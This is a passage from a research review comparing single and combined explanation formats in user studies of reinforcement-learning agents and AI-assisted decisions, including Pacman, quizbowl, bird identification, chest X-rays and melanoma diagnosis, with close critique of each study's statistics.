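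At three decision points, the group with both formats made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. At one of those points, a student without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Students with both formats tried to weigh the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health all at once. One complained that "it was confusing all around to figure out the main factor for movement".

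The timing data support the complaint. Suppose students take three minutes without explanations, and heatmaps and reward bars each add one minute when shown alone, so that both together should take five minutes. At every decision point, the combined group took longer than this kind of sum. The interaction effect on time was therefore positive, though nobody tested for an interaction effect on understanding. The combined group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. In an extended account of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) describe the cognitive load of the combination as disproportionately high.

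### Heatmaps on strategy summaries

Anderson and colleagues chose the maps by hand. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether the choice of situations matters and whether heatmaps help further when the situations are well chosen. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One played for the normal game score, one received rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

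In one study, 133 people recruited online were assigned to four groups. Two groups saw clips from random moments of play, and two saw clips selected by the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV algorithm. For each type of clip, one of the two groups also saw a green heatmap over the game. Participants selected the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose the better player from each pair of agents.

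| Measure | Random clips | Random clips with heatmaps | Selected clips | Selected clips with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for important objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better player chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Without heatmaps, selecting the clips raised both the object score (p = .008) and the share of correct choices between agents (p = .014). Adding heatmaps to the selected clips raised the object score by only 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.8, and the share of correct choices by only 1 percentage point, with a margin of about 14.

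Heatmaps may have done harm when the clips were random. The object score fell by half, but the p-value was .965 because the tests were one-sided, for improvement only. A two-sided test would give about .07. Two-sided tests would also weaken the results in favour of heatmaps. Huber and colleagues describe two of these as marginally significant, the better choice of player with random clips (p = .062) and the better written descriptions with selected clips (p = .088), but both p-values would roughly double.

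The improvement in the descriptions, from 1.50 to 2.13 points, also has a simpler explanation. For all three agents, participants got a point for writing that the agent focused on Pacman or its surroundings. The green area was usually on or around Pacman, so they could earn the point by reporting what they saw. Such an answer gives real information about the agent but does not distinguish its strategy from those of the other agents.

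Most participants did not mention the heatmaps when justifying their answers. Some found the green area hard to follow in a moving picture, and others could not tell what it implied about the quality of play. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what to attend to. Among the 17 participants with advanced AI experience whose choices of player were counted, those who saw heatmaps did better than those who did not, but each group had only four or five of these participants.

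### Reward bars on strategy summaries

Septon and colleagues replaced the heatmaps with reward bars, which they expected people to find easier to interpret. After exclusions, 127 people judged agents driving on a simulated highway and 159 judged Pacman agents. The four groups again saw random or selected moments, with or without the reward bars. Participants compared pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and changing lanes, and judged which one the agent prioritized or whether it weighted them equally.

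Reward bars clearly helped. People who saw random clips with reward bars did better than people who saw selected clips without them, both in the highway setting (p = .017) and in Pacman (p < .001). Without reward bars, people did better with selected clips than with random ones only in Pacman. With reward bars, selecting the clips brought no significant improvement in either setting, so the study found no overall benefit from combining the two.

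Septon and colleagues nevertheless see a benefit in cases where the agent's preferences were close. The table shows the share of correct answers in two such cases.

| Preference to identify | Random clips | Selected clips | Random images with reward bars | Selected images with reward bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed over changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Blue ghosts over normal pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

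On the highway question, participants who saw the combination scored 11 points higher than those who saw random images with reward bars (margin of error about 17). On the Pacman question, they scored only 1 point higher than those who saw selected clips. Nobody did well on the Pacman question, since guessing among its three answers would have been right a third of the time.

The design put the summaries at a disadvantage when they were combined with reward bars. Groups without the bars watched videos, while groups with them saw one still image from each moment, because the bars change over time. The combined group therefore did not see the movement before and after each decision, which is much of what a summary normally shows. A fair test would keep the video and pause it when the bars appear.

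The task also suited reward bars unusually well. Septon and colleagues determined what each Pacman agent preferred by watching its actions and Q-values over several games. The bars display Q-values for the same rewards, so participants could often read the answer from them. One participant wrote that the graph clearly showed the agent's preference for normal pills. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this match between explanation and task may have left little for the summaries to add.

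### Reward bars with the outcome of another action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) paired reward bars with a different kind of video. Starting from a given moment on the highway, the program forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its normal policy for seven steps. The video shows the real car and a red rectangle marking where it would have gone. This method keeps the situation the same, changes the action and shows the consequences, unlike the image counterfactuals discussed earlier.

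To find informative moments, the program compares where the two paths end:

importance = |V(end of real path) − V(end of alternative path)|

V is the agent's estimate of how good a situation is. A lane change that the agent reverses a second later scores low because both paths end in much the same place.

Participants in both studies saw four moments for each of three agents and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people used all three kinds, each with a different agent.

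| Study | Clips only | Outcome videos | Reward bars | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, separate groups | 31% | 42% | 45% | 64% |
| Second, same people | Not tested | 40% | 48% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part alone in both studies (p < .001). The gain over reward bars was 19 points in the first study and 15 in the second. The first study also had a group with neither format, so the interaction effect can be estimated at 64 − 42 − 45 + 31 = +8 points. Practice may have raised the combination's scores in the second study, where people always used it last, but it cannot explain the gain in the first.

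Some or all of the 19-point difference could come from being able to compare two sets of reward bars. People with reward bars alone saw them only for the action the agent chose, while the combined group saw bars for both the chosen action and the alternative, as well as the video. A further group with both sets of bars and no video would show how much the video contributed.

The scores for the single formats are also hard to interpret. If participants could choose between only two answers, guessing would score 50 percent, and both single formats scored below that. Amitai and colleagues call these results better than random, which would make sense if participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, as in the earlier study by Septon and colleagues. The comparison between groups holds either way, but the number of possible answers affects how much understanding a score of 64 percent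 represents.

Participants did not enjoy the combined explanation, although it helped them most. In the second study, 53 percent ranked it last, and one participant called it too confusing. Amitai and colleagues suspect mental overload and propose letting users reveal the parts one at a time.

### When the second format added something

Only the pairing of reward bars with outcome videos clearly beat its better part.

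| Study | Better single format | Added format | Combination gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Probably reward bars | Heatmaps | Not tested |
| Huber and colleagues | Selected clips | Heatmaps | +1 point in choosing the better player |
| Septon and colleagues | Reward bars | Selected moments | Not significant overall |
| Amitai and colleagues, first study | Reward bars | Outcome videos | +19 points |
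| Amitai and colleagues, second study | Reward bars | Outcome videos | +15 points |

The gains are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. In three of the studies, the questions were mainly about an agent's goals or strategy. Reward bars name the possible goals and attach a number to each, so a user who wants to know whether an agent prefers speed to changing lanes can compare two bars. A user answering the same question from a heatmap has to identify the highlighted object, guess whether the agent is seeking or avoiding it, and infer what the agent will do in response. Pacman agents with different goals may all attend to the area around Pacman, which makes their heatmaps look alike.

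A heatmap should be more useful when knowing where an agent looks is enough to answer the question. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) tested this with two agents playing the video game Breakout. One had learned to rely on hint pixels, extra marks in the picture, instead of on the game itself. The two agents looked nearly identical in ordinary videos. After watching the same videos with heatmaps, 67.7 percent of 31 students said that the agent relying on hint pixels attended to them, and 58.1 percent identified the other agent as more robust. All the students saw the plain videos first, so the second viewing may have helped a little, but that alone could hardly have drawn their attention to the hint pixels.

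The effect of reward bars also depends on the task. The bars helped people describe an agent and identify its preferences, but gave no consistent advantage in the only study that asked people to predict its next action. To predict an action, a user also needs to know how the agent will assess a new situation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) raises a related concern about heatmaps. Researchers often use them to draw conclusions about an agent's behaviour over many frames, but it is unclear whether heatmaps support such conclusions.

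### Language and later counterfactuals

None of the four studies added written explanations. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) tested language on its own, with 231 people and a simulated self-driving car. Participants saw the car's policy as a decision tree, one of two written descriptions, or a short program. All four formats came from the same tree, so their content varied much less than in most comparisons of formats. Participants predicted the car's actions before and after seeing the explanation. They rated text as more usable than the tree, but the tree improved their predictions more. No group saw text and tree together, so the study does not show whether text would make the tree easier to use or only add reading.

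Later work also gives reason for caution about counterfactuals. *ACTER* (2024) presents a method that shows sequences of actions by which an agent could have avoided a failure. In its user study, people preferred these counterfactuals to simpler explanations but did not become better at diagnosing or correcting failures. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the method of Amitai and colleagues works only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. A real car can turn its wheel by any amount, so it has no obvious second-best action to show. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

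## Experiments in which people decide with AI advice

In most of the experiments described so far, people tried to work out what an AI system would do or what it was aiming for. In the experiments below, people had their own task, such as answering a quiz question or identifying a bird, and an AI system gave them advice. The researchers scored people's final decisions against the correct answers.

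### Accuracy and over-reliance

People can make good decisions without understanding an AI if they defer to one that is usually right. Suppose two doctors each diagnose 100 patients with advice from the X-ray classifier f, which is correct for 80 of them. The first doctor always accepts the advice, and the second sometimes rejects it.

| | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct diagnoses |
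|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| Second doctor | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |

The first doctor over-relies on f every time it is wrong, and the second does so in 8 of those 20 cases. Accuracy does not show this difference because the second doctor also rejected some good advice. If f were right about only half of the patients and the doctors accepted good and bad advice at the same rates as before, the first would score 50 percent and the second 72.5 percent.

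For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the relation is

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − o)

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a is how often the person accepts correct advice, and o is how often the person accepts wrong advice. An explanation that only makes f sound more convincing might raise both a and o by 10 points. With p at 80 percent, accuracy then rises by 6 points (8 gained and 2 lost), although the doctor understands f no better. Better understanding should raise a and lower o. A study therefore needs to report the two rates separately, or at least include as many wrong outputs as right ones, so that deference alone brings no gain. Even a low rate of over-reliance is not proof of understanding, because a doctor who reads X-rays well can reject wrong advice without knowing anything about f.

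In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) measured how much a model's verdict by itself helps people detect deceptive reviews. Explanations without the verdict improved accuracy only slightly, while showing the verdict improved it by more than 20 percent in relative terms. For someone who starts at 50 percent accuracy, that would be a gain of at least 10 percentage points.

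When people could see the model's prediction, explanations led to about the same accuracy as a statement that the model performs well. This suggests the explanations may have worked mainly by making people more willing to follow the model. Lai and Tan describe a trade-off in which people perform better but leave more of the decision to the model.

### A quiz game with all eight combinations

Quizbowl is a quiz game in which each question appears word by word, starting with obscure clues and ending with easy ones. A player can interrupt at any point to answer. Players gain ten points for a correct answer and lose five for a wrong one.

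Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave players an AI teammate that works like a search engine. It compares the words revealed so far with Wikipedia pages and old quiz questions, and proposes the answer that belongs to the closest match. It could show players three kinds of help:

- Guesses are the ten best answers with their scores. For a question about a river whose central basin is called "the cuvette", the list began with the Congo River at 0.1987 and the Zambezi at 0.1121.
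- Evidence consists of passages from the documents that best match the question, and is a form of example-based explanation.
- Highlights mark the words in the question that also matter in those passages, and are a form of feature attribution.

The matching documents determine the answer, so the evidence shows what the system relied on. Feng and Boyd-Graber chose this kind of model so that unfaithful explanations would not complicate their test of whether people can use explanations.

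The program randomly switched each kind of help on or off for every question, which gave eight conditions. The analysis covered 30 quiz enthusiasts, who gave 1,983 answers, and 30 novices recruited from an online work platform, who gave 600. The enthusiasts competed against each other, while the novices played alone. Feng and Boyd-Graber used a regression to separate the effect of each combination from the effects of player skill and question difficulty.

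Highlights were the most helpful single format for experts, and evidence was the most helpful for novices. Experts who saw both gained more than the sum of the two separate effects. Novices showed no such extra gain, and guesses and evidence together helped them less than the sum of their separate effects.

Feng and Boyd-Graber call these differences "combo gain" and "combo loss", which are interaction effects in this report's terms. Two formats that each help experts and interact positively must also have a positive combination gain. For novices, highlights and evidence together could have helped more than evidence alone, even without an interaction.

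The experts' extra gain came from a feature that not every combination would have. When both formats were on, the program also highlighted the matching words inside the evidence, which neither format did alone. A player could see at a glance that "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" appeared both in the question and in a passage about Thoreau. In cognitive load theory, such a link reduces the search that causes split attention.

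The contrast between experts and novices is less certain. The novices gave 600 answers across eight conditions, or about 75 per condition. If their accuracy was near 50 percent, an interaction effect estimated from four such conditions has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the experts. The regression can narrow these margins somewhat, but the experiment could still have missed a sizeable extra gain among novices.

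Participants without help did not see the AI's answer, whereas those shown the evidence panel did. The evidence may therefore have helped novices partly because it came with the AI's answer.

Timing was the clearest sign of over-reliance. Novices answered much later than experts without help, but at about the same point in the question as experts with it, although less accurately. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, whereas experts could ignore its bad suggestions. Novices had no opponents, so they would have lost only time by waiting for easier clues. But they were paid workers who had to answer at least twenty questions, and some may have accepted a plausible answer to finish sooner.

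The regression compares answers given at the same point in the question, so it leaves out any accuracy that novices lost by answering earlier. Its estimates may therefore overstate how much novices benefited from the help.

The evidence seems to have helped experts on one question and misled them on another. Twelve experts answered a question on Thoreau's *Civil Disobedience*. The three who saw the evidence all answered correctly before the halfway point, while the earliest correct answer without it came 72 percent of the way through the question. On the other question, the system correctly proposed Copernicus, with evidence that a preface to his book "was not actually by him". Three experts rejected the guess and answered incorrectly. The passage supported Copernicus, but Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that the word "not" misled people reading quickly.

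To use the evidence in this game, players had to look away from the question while it continued. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experienced players know when they can look away. This may explain why novices did not benefit more from the additional help, although research on expertise reversal suggests they would. The result may not apply to tasks without time pressure.

### Choosing explanations for each player

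If the best combination depends on the player and the question, a program could choose it each time. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) tested this idea in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, using the same game with a neural network as the teammate. Players now always saw the AI's best guess, which makes it easier to separate the effect of explanations from that of advice. Highlights in the evidence became a separate option, and a new option called Autopilot coloured the guess red when the system recommended answering at once. Players could receive any of twenty combinations.

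Before each question, the selector predicts how well the player would do with each arrangement, using information such as the system's confidence, the player's earlier results and the amount of highlighted text. It measures performance as the chance of beating an opponent, so a correct answer counts for 0.3 halfway through the question but only 0.05 at the end. The selector also has to try arrangements whose effects are not yet known, which may give the player poor help for a while. It updates its predictions as the player continues.

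Twenty quiz experts played a tournament of 144 new questions, and twenty online workers answered 60 questions each. Showing selected explanations worked better than showing none, all of them, a random choice, or the best fixed combination from the 2019 experiment. Among the online workers, only those with selected explanations performed about as well as the AI alone.

These results are evidence against showing everything by default, but not evidence that single explanations are better than combined ones, because the selector could choose several at once. Each online worker saw an average of only three questions per arrangement, so the selector may have learned general rules, such as when any player needs evidence, more than personal preferences. The online workers could also reach the AI's level by following its advice, in which case the improvement would reflect deferring to the AI at the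 right times. The comparison needs repeating with more people because the twenty online workers were divided among several conditions.

*X-Selector*, a program presented in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024), chooses combinations with a different aim. For each combination x and situation c, it estimates

P(d_u = d | c, x)

which is the probability that the user will make decision d. It then shows the combination expected to bring the user's decision closest to the AI's suggestion. The quiz selector aims for correct and early answers, whereas X-Selector aims for agreement. If the suggestion is wrong, X-Selector will therefore favour the explanations most likely to lead the user into the same mistake. It could raise accuracy with a reliable AI while making over-reliance worse.

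### Text, audio and charts

Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, compared explanation formats in a task without time pressure. They asked 375 people to each rate the credibility of four claims from fact-checking websites on a scale from 1 to 100. A rating was correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale.

The text explanation included the system's verdict on the claim, the probability that it was true, how many web articles supported or opposed it, and the average credibility of the sources. The audio version was a computer voice reading the same text. The graphical version showed the numbers in three charts. One group received the charts with the text, another received the charts with the audio, and a control group received no AI advice.

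| Explanation | People | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no AI advice | 80 | 34.1% |
| Charts | 57 | 38.6% |
| Text | 62 | 47.2% |
| Text and charts | 61 | 49.6% |
| Audio | 58 | 55.6% |
| Audio and charts | 57 | 55.3% |

Robbemond and colleagues conclude that charts with text or audio worked better than charts alone, and the figures support this. The difference was 11.0 points for text and 16.7 for audio, each with a margin of error of about 9 points if all ratings are treated as independent.

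The results do not support adding charts to text or audio explanations. Text with charts scored 2.4 points above text alone, and audio with charts scored 0.3 points below audio alone, with margins of error of about 9 points. Robbemond and colleagues found neither difference significant. Charts alone did worse than text or audio alone, so comparing a combination only with charts greatly overstates the benefit of combining.

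For the less credible claims, text with charts and text alone had almost identical effects, at 0.51 and 0.49 standard deviations. Only text with charts improved significantly on the control group, but with effects this close, that doesn't show that adding charts helped.

The charts also contained less information than the text, showing the probability and the article counts but not the opening sentence with the system's verdict. Some of the advantage of adding text or audio may come from that sentence. The interaction effect is not meaningful here either, because the control group had no AI. The separate effects of text and charts both include the benefit of receiving advice, so summing them counts that benefit twice.

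A larger problem is that the AI was always right, so the experiment cannot separate understanding from deference. Anyone who copied the stated probability onto the scale would have scored 100 percent. Accuracy across all groups rose from 35.5 percent on the first claim to 63.2 percent on the fourth. The claims came in random order, one directly after another, so people probably learned little about how to judge claims. More likely, they became more willing to agree with the system. The change was largest among those who disagreed with it most at the start.

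Audio did better than text, both alone and with charts. This matches the learning experiments in which narration worked better than printed words, but the 5.7-point difference between audio with charts and text with charts is within the margin of error. People may also have skipped parts of the text, which is harder to do with audio. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the formats.

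### When the explanation is wrong

An AI can give the right advice with a wrong explanation, or explain wrong advice convincingly. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, separated the advice from the explanation in an experiment with 136 people who identified birds from photographs. Participants first named the species on their own, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and decided again. One group received sentences about the bird's features, and the other received the three training images most similar to the photograph.

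Each person saw twelve birds, three for each combination of right or wrong advice and right or wrong explanation. A sentence counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, and the images counted as correct if all three showed that species. These criteria test factual accuracy and consistency, not faithfulness, so images of other species counted as a wrong explanation even if the network did treat them as the closest matches.

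Recording people's first decisions makes it possible to calculate how often those who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often those who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice. Final accuracy mixes these two rates. The AI was right half the time, so someone who always followed it would score 50 percent.

| Group | Explanation | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
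|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | Sentences | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts | Images | 8.3% | 43.0% |
| Experts | Sentences | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts | Images | 45.8% | 55.4% |

The non-experts improved a lot but never passed the AI's 50 percent. They could have improved this much by following almost all of its advice, so we can't infer much about their understanding from the improvement. The experts did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone, so they must have rejected at least some of its mistakes.

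When the AI named the wrong species, experts whose first answer was correct kept it in 57 percent of cases if at least two of the three images did not show the species the AI had named, but in only 29 percent if all three did. Images that did not fit the AI's answer seem to have made experts doubt it, while images that did fit seem to have made it more convincing. Sentences had no comparable effect.

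The same kind of mismatch did harm when the AI was right. Non-experts followed correct advice 26 percentage points less often if the images disagreed with it, but only 3 points less often if the sentences were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people notice a mismatch between pictures more easily than a mistake in a description. People therefore seem to treat images that agree with the advice as a sign that it is correct. A combined explanation also lets them check whether its parts agree, which is useful only if the parts tend to disagree when the AI is wrong. Nobody in this experiment saw sentences and images together, unlike in the chest X-ray experiment with clinicians in the next section.

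Spitzer and colleagues also asked whether participants prefer to think in words or pictures. Those who preferred words made better decisions with sentences, and less verbal participants did better with images (p = .044). This could be a reason to offer both, so each person can use the one that suits them. However, the study tested 18 hypotheses, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

Participants with a verbal style who received sentences were 63.5 percent accurate when the sentence was correct and 51.0 percent accurate when it was not, the largest drop of any group that received sentences. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 16 people, for whom the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, larger than the drop itself. If the drop is real, the people who benefit most from a format may also be the most easily misled by it.

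Farmer and Ho (2025), in *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, studied other traits in a geography-guessing task. They found that experience and the personality trait of openness influenced which kind of explanation helped people and AI do better together than either did alone. They suggest tailoring explanations to the user. Given this finding and the one on verbal style, combining explanations could help some users and hurt others, which an average over all users would hide. But detecting such differences takes a large study, because they are interactions between the person and the explanation format.

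### Whether people read the explanations

All these comparisons assume that people look at the explanations they receive. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that many people hardly do. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then after seeing the AI's suggestion. One group received no explanation. The others saw how much each fact about the student had mattered to the suggestion, shown as coloured highlights, a text or a bar chart.

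In the later part of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87 percent missed the instruction. Spillner and colleagues point out that it came with the easiest student, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to keep reading. In 44.8 percent of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on their final decision. In general, they took about 46 percent less time when the AI agreed with them.

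Accuracy still rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent with the AI's help. The AI itself was right in 11 of 15 cases, or 73 percent, so people could have done about as well by accepting every suggestion without reading the explanation. Final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for those that took more than twenty seconds. People probably spent longer on the harder cases, so this does not show that reading the explanations made their decisions worse.

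The format affected decision time more clearly. Compared with no explanation, final decisions took about 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with the chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. These figures are rough because the text and chart came from a later round of the study that used a different AI. Nobody saw two formats together, but if people barely read a combined explanation, it could fail to help them even if its parts would have complemented each other. Recording where people look, as Feng and Boyd-Graber propose, would help show whether an explanation failed because people didn't read it.

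Longer and better-looking explanations may also lead to misplaced confidence. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested explanations of a language model's answers to questions about short passages. Their 136 participants saw heatmaps made by people or programs, texts written by people or ChatGPT, or no explanation. The AI was wrong half the time, far more often than one would expect of current models on such passages.

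Performance did not differ significantly between the formats. People who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to score lower. The test's design partly explains this, since anyone who believed every answer would have been misled half the time. But this gap between people's trust and satisfaction and their performance could not have appeared in an experiment with an AI that was always right. Heatmaps from integrated gradients, a method that scores how much each word contributed to the answer, received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality and trust, but the people who saw them had the highest scores.

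## Studies with clinicians

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students judge chest X-rays with AI advice. Unlike the bird experiment, the study tested two explanation formats together as well as separately.

### Heatmaps and text for chest X-rays

Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, with a heatmap, with a text explanation, or with both. The conditions came in random order. The advice was a single finding, such as pneumonia. Participants also read patient information, then rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The best-performing fifth earned double pay. The study was aimed at people with training in chest X-rays who were not specialist radiologists.

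The same classifier gave all the advice, so the conditions differed only in the explanation. Participants, however, believed they were using four different AI models. Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps, and a decoder trained on the radiology-report collection described earlier generated the texts. The researchers chose the images so that the advice was right 70 percent of the time, as judged by the majority vote of three radiologists.

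Accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the advice was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 7.3 points lower than with both formats and 6.2 points lower than with the heatmap alone (both p < .05). Kayser and colleagues conclude that text leads to over-reliance and that adding a heatmap reduces it.

Based on the two figures, the combination was only about 1.1 points better than the heatmap alone. The heatmap was the better single format for these cases, so this difference is the combination gain. It is much too small to establish with 24 X-rays on which the advice was wrong. On this evidence, developers who already show text have a reason to add a heatmap, but there is little reason to add text if they show only a heatmap.

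The over-reliance doesn't show in the overall result because text also made people accept more correct advice. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3 percent of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8 percent in the other conditions. A loss of 7.3 points on the 30 percent of cases with wrong advice lowers the overall result by 2.2 points, and a gain of about 3.1 points on the other 70 percent would cancel it. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, text alone would be about 2 points behind the combination. With an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, text alone would be about 2 points ahead, although doctors would be just as easy to mislead.

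Participants' opinions fit this pattern. They ranked the text model best on average, slightly ahead of the combination, and ranked the heatmap model last. They also estimated that the heatmap model was 17 percent less accurate than the text model, though both gave equally accurate advice.

Explanations slowed participants, who needed 36.0 seconds per X-ray without one, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The difference between text alone and both was not significant. If the separate delays had added up, the combination would have taken 46.4 seconds. The doctors may have found the two easy to read together, or they may have skipped part of the explanation. In Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, by contrast, combining two formats added more time than the sum of their separate delays. Compared with no explanation, the combination of heatmap and text would add about twelve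 minutes per hundred X-rays.

### When the explanation matches the advice

The three radiologists also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median into a better and a worse half. Combined with whether the advice was right or wrong, this split gives four cases, each illustrated here with an X-ray from the study.

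| Case | Advice | Explanation | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Poor | The AI suggested atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung | The poor explanation helped participants notice the error |
| Confusing | Right | Poor | The AI recognised aspiration, in which material enters the lungs | Participants did worse than without an explanation |
| Misleading | Wrong | Good | The AI suggested alveolar haemorrhage, bleeding in the air sacs | The explanation drew participants into agreeing |
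| Convincing | Right | Good | The AI recognised pneumonia | Accuracy was high, especially with text |

The radiologists rated how well each explanation picked out signs that would be relevant to the suggested finding, so an explanation of wrong advice could still be rated as good. For example, a patient might have haze in the right lung from a cause other than pneumonia. If the AI suggests pneumonia, marks the haze and describes it accurately, the explanation is largely correct even though the diagnosis is wrong.

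In the revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matches the quality of the advice, participants given both text and a heatmap were 6.3 points more accurate than those given no explanation (p < .005), 7.1 points more accurate than those given text alone, and 4.5 points more accurate than those given the heatmap alone. The paper reports 76.5 percent accuracy for text alone, which implies about 83.6 percent for both formats, 77.3 percent for no explanation, and 79.1 percent for the heatmap alone.

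| Matched cases | No text | Text |
|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Heatmap | 79.1% | 83.6% |

Accuracy with text and a heatmap together was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 4.5 points higher than with the heatmap alone. Text did not improve accuracy by itself but seemed to help alongside a heatmap, with an interaction effect of 83.6 − 79.1 − 76.5 + 77.3 = +5.3 points. The paper also reports a 4.3-point rise for combined explanations in matched cases but does not specify the comparison.

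These numbers show that participants responded to the quality of the combined explanation. A doctor who accepted advice whenever the explanation was good and rejected it whenever the explanation was poor would, by definition, be right in every matched case and wrong in every mismatched one. Anyone who leans towards this rule will therefore be more accurate in matched cases and less accurate in mismatched ones.

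When the quality of the explanation didn't match the correctness of the advice, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps (p < .05) and by 3.9 points with heatmaps and text together (p = .06). When the advice was right and the explanation poor, participants with both formats were 5.7 points less accurate than those with text alone. They had noticed that the explanation was poor and wrongly concluded that the advice was wrong. But when the advice was wrong and the explanation good, text alone made people 10.1 percent more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did.

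A doctor with a new patient cannot tell which of the four cases applies without knowing whether the AI's advice is right, and a doctor who knew that would not need the explanation. For the same reason, a hospital cannot show combined explanations only where they help. Users can expect the average effect over all cases, and the study found no significant benefit on average.

Developers can influence the average, because it depends on how often good explanations accompany correct advice. They can measure this before anyone uses the system by having radiologists rate a sample of explanations. The study does not show how often this would happen in a hospital, because the researchers selected images to spread the ratings as evenly as possible.

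The ratings measure clinical correctness rather than faithfulness. Suppose the classifier f correctly reports pneumonia, but because of a piece of medical tubing. A faithful heatmap would mark the tubing, and radiologists would rate it as poor. A doctor who saw the heatmap and rejected the advice would get this patient wrong, yet would understand f better than a colleague who accepted it. The study would count this error as harm from a confusing explanation. Kayser and colleagues chose to score diagnoses because they considered radiological predictions too nuanced for a forward simulation test, so their results measure joint performance and only indirectly measure understanding.

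The gain in matched cases is also based on a comparison of partly different X-rays. An image can have a good text and a poor heatmap, so it may count as matched in one condition and mismatched in another. For the condition without explanations, the researchers used the average rating of the other three. Differences between the sets of images could affect the result, because the variance in image difficulty was five times the variance in participants' skill (0.295 compared with 0.059, in log-odds). The statistical model includes a term for each image's difficulty, which reduces the problem, but a comparison in which only the explanation changed would be more reliable.

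In the appendix, Kayser and colleagues allow for the number of comparisons with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of them with

0.05 · k / m

The largest p-value that falls below its limit counts as significant, as do all smaller ones. Some effects were no longer significant after this correction, but the benefit of the combination in matched cases remained significant. The over-reliance finding is less secure than this benefit because its p-values before correction were reported only as below .05.

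Viewing conditions may matter too, since participants worked online. Radiographers and students in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also used their own devices, which do not show X-rays as well as clinical screens do, and their accuracy was lower than expected.

### Marked regions and written reasons for melanoma

All four conditions in the X-ray study included AI advice, so the study cannot show how much the advice itself contributed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of advice and explanation separately. In the second half of 2022, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, judged whether magnified photographs showed melanomas or harmless moles. They first worked without AI, then with its diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and an explanation.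 At least two weeks passed between rounds.

The system bases its diagnosis of a photograph on features that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge or thick branching lines. It reports melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The written part of the explanation lists the features the system found, so it describes a real step in computing the output. A white outline shows where Grad-CAM locates each feature. The dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected coloured heatmaps because the colours hid the skin underneath.

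To train the network, Chanda and colleagues minimised a loss with two parts:

L = L_C + 10 · L_A

L_C is large when the network predicts the wrong features, and L_A is large when its heatmaps differ from the regions that dermatologists marked. L_A trains the network to focus on the same regions as dermatologists, which also makes its outlines more plausible. To test faithfulness, the researchers scrambled the pixels that Grad-CAM marked and measured how much the output changed.

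| | No AI | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
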